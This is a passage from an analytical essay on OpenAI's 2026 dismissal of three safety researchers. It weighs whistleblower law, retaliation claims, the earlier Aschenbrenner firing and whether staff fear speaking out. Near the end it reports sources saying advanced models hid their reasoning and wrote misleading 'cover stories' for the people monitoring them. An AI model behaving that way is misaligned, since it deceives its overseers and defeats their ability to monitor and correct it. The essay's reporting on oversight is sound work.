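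She could argue that an evaluator working with the company's consent is part of its internal safety process. That seems fair, but SB 53 protects internal reports only if they are made to managers or certain colleagues, and a METR researcher is neither, even when working in the company's offices.

British law deals with this better. Under section 43C of the Employment Rights Act, a protected disclosure made to an outsider through a procedure the employer has authorised counts as one made to the employer. A worker in London whose company had told its staff to report safety problems to METR could therefore use the Act's easiest route, without having to justify going outside the company. But she would still have to follow the procedure, so a ban on Signal could matter in Britain too.

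The three researchers would probably do better to rely on what they said inside OpenAI. Korbak raised concerns about monitorability and METR's limited access, and Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and an executive. If SB 53 covers them, as their jobs suggest, it protects reports to managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. They would have to show that their concerns were specific enough. A warning that a particular OpenAI model had become too hard to monitor safely might qualify, but a warning that the industry might adopt unreadable models sounds like a dispute about research policy.

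If the researchers could also show that their reports contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to meet SB 53's high standard of proof, and it could hardly do that by repeating that its policies were clear.

### Retaliation or a genuine breach?

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, stresses the order of events. Altman endorsed employee-like access for evaluators on 12 September, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord on outside auditing on 29 September, and two days later the company dismissed its point of contact for an outside evaluator. Koch is not neutral, since he founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

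OpenAI's security team inspected the phones about a week before the dismissals, which was before the accord, and The Information's article gave the company an obvious reason to start an inquiry. The timing therefore reflects less badly on OpenAI than it appears to. A company can also promise evaluators access without letting each employee decide what to give them.

A better argument that the dismissals were retaliatory is that the three were challenging the company over outside oversight at the time. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep its intellectual property away from outside groups, while Korbak complained that METR would not see enough. In his last week, Balesni asked colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had publicly promised far more. He says nobody had a good answer. OpenAI's narrower agreements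 in November are at least consistent with the company wanting fewer people inside pressing for broader ones.

The three researchers' opinions alone can't explain why OpenAI chose to dismiss them, because many of their colleagues had also spoken up. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition for pacing, and OpenAI evidently didn't dismiss most of them. Pachocki had also warned publicly about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The three researchers' work might explain the choice, because it involved pressing for commitments that would have restricted the company.

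However, a real leak inquiry would probably have led to the same people. Investigators who suspected Greenblatt would have started with the employees who talked to him, and most of those employees wanted outsiders to see more. OpenAI's dismissal of outspoken supporters of outside oversight is therefore roughly what one would expect under either explanation.

OpenAI had serious security problems. On 13 October, the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom it accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, employees had complained for years that too many people could see the company's secrets, and in August an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure. These problems make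 it more believable that OpenAI was tightening its rules for everyone, but they don't implicate the three researchers.

That suggests a third explanation that fits much of what both sides say. OpenAI may have tolerated informal contact with safety organisations for years, become frightened by leaks, and then punished conduct that everyone had considered normal in August. The researchers describe something similar in their letter, where they write that norms seem to be shifting. In that case, the dismissals would not be retaliation for raising safety concerns, but "clear policies" would be a poor description of the rules.

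The lack of written reasons is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest, because American employers often avoid putting reasons for dismissal in writing in case a court later reads them. However, protecting the researchers' privacy does not justify withholding written reasons, since Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns.

The most useful document would be the security team's investigation report, as executives saw it before deciding on the dismissals. If it identified a secret, the outsider who received it, the date and the rule then in force, OpenAI's account would be much stronger. If it listed only contact with METR and deleted messages whose contents nobody knew, the researchers would seem at most to have used the wrong channel, and dismissal would seem harsh. If it described their campaign for outside access as a problem in itself, that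 would be strong evidence of retaliation.

Korbak and Balesni probably used a channel that OpenAI had not approved, but so far no public evidence shows that either of them leaked a secret. Even if a report found a real breach, OpenAI might still have enforced a neglected rule only against its critics. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have dismissed a quieter colleague for the same conduct. Its disciplinary records would show whether it had dismissed less outspoken employees who used Signal with other outside partners.

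### The earlier dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers for alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, though what they had allegedly leaked was unclear at the time, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people, and Izmailov had also spent time there.

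That June, in *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi directed readers to a podcast in which Aschenbrenner gave his own account. Aschenbrenner said he had checked a planning document for anything sensitive and then shared it with three outside researchers for comment. His defence resembles Balesni's, since each man says he removed the secrets from a document before showing it to an outside expert. Both disputes therefore depend partly on who decides what counts as a secret.

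Aschenbrenner's dismissal raised a similar suspicion of a hidden motive. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Transformer noted that Aschenbrenner appeared not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return, which 95% of staff signed. But Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, and Daniel Kokotajlo also appeared not to have signed it, and both later left by choice. Loyalty to Altman might have influenced Aschenbrenner's dismissal, but it doesn't explain it on its own.

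Two disputed leak cases in under three years are not enough to show that OpenAI uses leak inquiries to remove critics. A company with valuable secrets will sometimes have to investigate its safety staff, who see a great deal and talk to outside experts more than most colleagues. But the repetition is a reason to want clearer rules, because in 2026 OpenAI's staff could still disagree about what a safety researcher may show an outsider, even after an earlier public argument over the same question.

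When OpenAI offered Aschenbrenner his nearly vested equity in return for signing an exit agreement, its exit papers still forbade criticism. Korbak, Balesni and Wang, by contrast, criticised the company by name a week after it dismissed them. Their exit terms don't appear to be public, but whatever they signed did not prevent this. They disputed the reasons for their dismissal in detail but said nothing about the secret designs at the centre of the inquiry, which their confidentiality agreements presumably covered.

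### Are OpenAI's staff afraid to speak?

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang warned publicly that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". These claims are plausible, because an employee who doesn't know which rule her colleagues broke can't be sure she is following it. The inspection of personal phones probably adds to the fear, since it suggests that others may read employees' private chats.

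But the claims come second-hand from people in a dispute with OpenAI, and nobody appears to have surveyed the staff before and after the dismissals. Some employees had raised concerns before then. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. That suggests employees could speak up but might not change anything, which is a different problem from being afraid to speak.

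In late November, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). Sources also said the most advanced models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

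The article is good evidence that the dismissals had not silenced everyone. Its sources described unreleased models to a journalist, which is riskier under American law than almost anything the three researchers admit to. But the article covers two companies and doesn't show how many of the sources worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity is weak evidence of a new fear, because the four people who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 while working at OpenAI also withheld their names.

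The dismissals may have discouraged people from talking to evaluators more than from talking to the press. A researcher who wants to describe hidden reasoning in an unreleased model can go to a reporter who will keep her name secret. If she goes to Apollo instead and is not on OpenAI's list, Apollo must involve the company before discussing the substance with her. She may well choose the reporter, even though Apollo could check her claim more expertly and would be much less likely to publish OpenAI's secrets.
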